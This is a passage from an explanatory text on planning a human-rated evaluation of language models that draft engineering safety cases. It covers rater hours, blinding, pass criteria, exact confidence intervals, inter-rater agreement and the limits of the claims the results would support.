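| 1 | 1 | 12 | 6 | 0.147 |

Rating one run instead of three saves 60 hours per rater and barely changes the standard error. The team therefore picks one run at random for each combination of model, wording and case, which gives 60 outputs. To see how much reruns vary, it adds a second run of one wording for each model and case, which gives another 12. It also adds the six experts' reference cases, rewritten in the same format, because no earlier team had scored a person's work alongside the model's. Each rater now has 78 documents to read, which takes 39 hours.

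The raters should be engineers who have not seen the reference cases. They receive the documents in random order, without knowing which model or prompt wording produced each one or whether a person wrote it. They can practise on outputs for the two development cases. Three practice groups of six would take another nine hours each, bringing the total to 48 hours before any meetings. The raters save their separate scores before discussing anything.

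This plan works only because the cases are small. At the same reading speed, a case as large as the 317-node cruise-control one would take more than six hours, and 78 of them would take each rater about three months. Adding one more small system to the plan would take each rater 6.5 hours, in addition to the work of writing its reference case.

### What the team could claim

An output passes if both raters accept it. Each system has five outputs, one for each wording, and counts as a success if at least four of them pass. Each model therefore gets six pass-or-fail results, one per system, and the other runs don't inflate that number.

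If the hosted model succeeds on all six systems, the exact 95 per cent interval for its success rate runs from 54 to 100 per cent. If it succeeds on five, the interval runs from 36 to 99.6 per cent. If the team had scored all eight systems instead of setting two aside for tuning, and the model had succeeded on every one, the lower end would have been 63 per cent.

The result also depends on how often the raters agree. Suppose each rater accepts 70 per cent of the outputs, and a system's outputs pass or fail independently. If the raters always agree, a system has a 53 per cent chance of counting as a success. If they agree no more often than chance, they jointly accept only 49 per cent of the outputs, and the chance of success falls to 18 per cent, although each rater still accepts 70 per cent. The team should therefore also publish the number of successes by each rater's judgements alone.

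Suppose the hosted model succeeds on five systems. The team could then write:

> In tests on the dates given, this snapshot drafted safety cases for six systems. For five of them, two engineers both accepted the first draft in at least four of five wordings. The reference cases had about 25 nodes each. This result is compatible with a success rate on similar systems of anywhere from 36 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

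The team could not tell whether the hazard list helped, because every prompt contained it. Testing that would require a second set of prompts without the list, and another 60 outputs to read. The team also could not easily tell which model was better, because even if the hosted model did better on five of the six systems and the open model on one, the sign test would give a p-value of 0.22.
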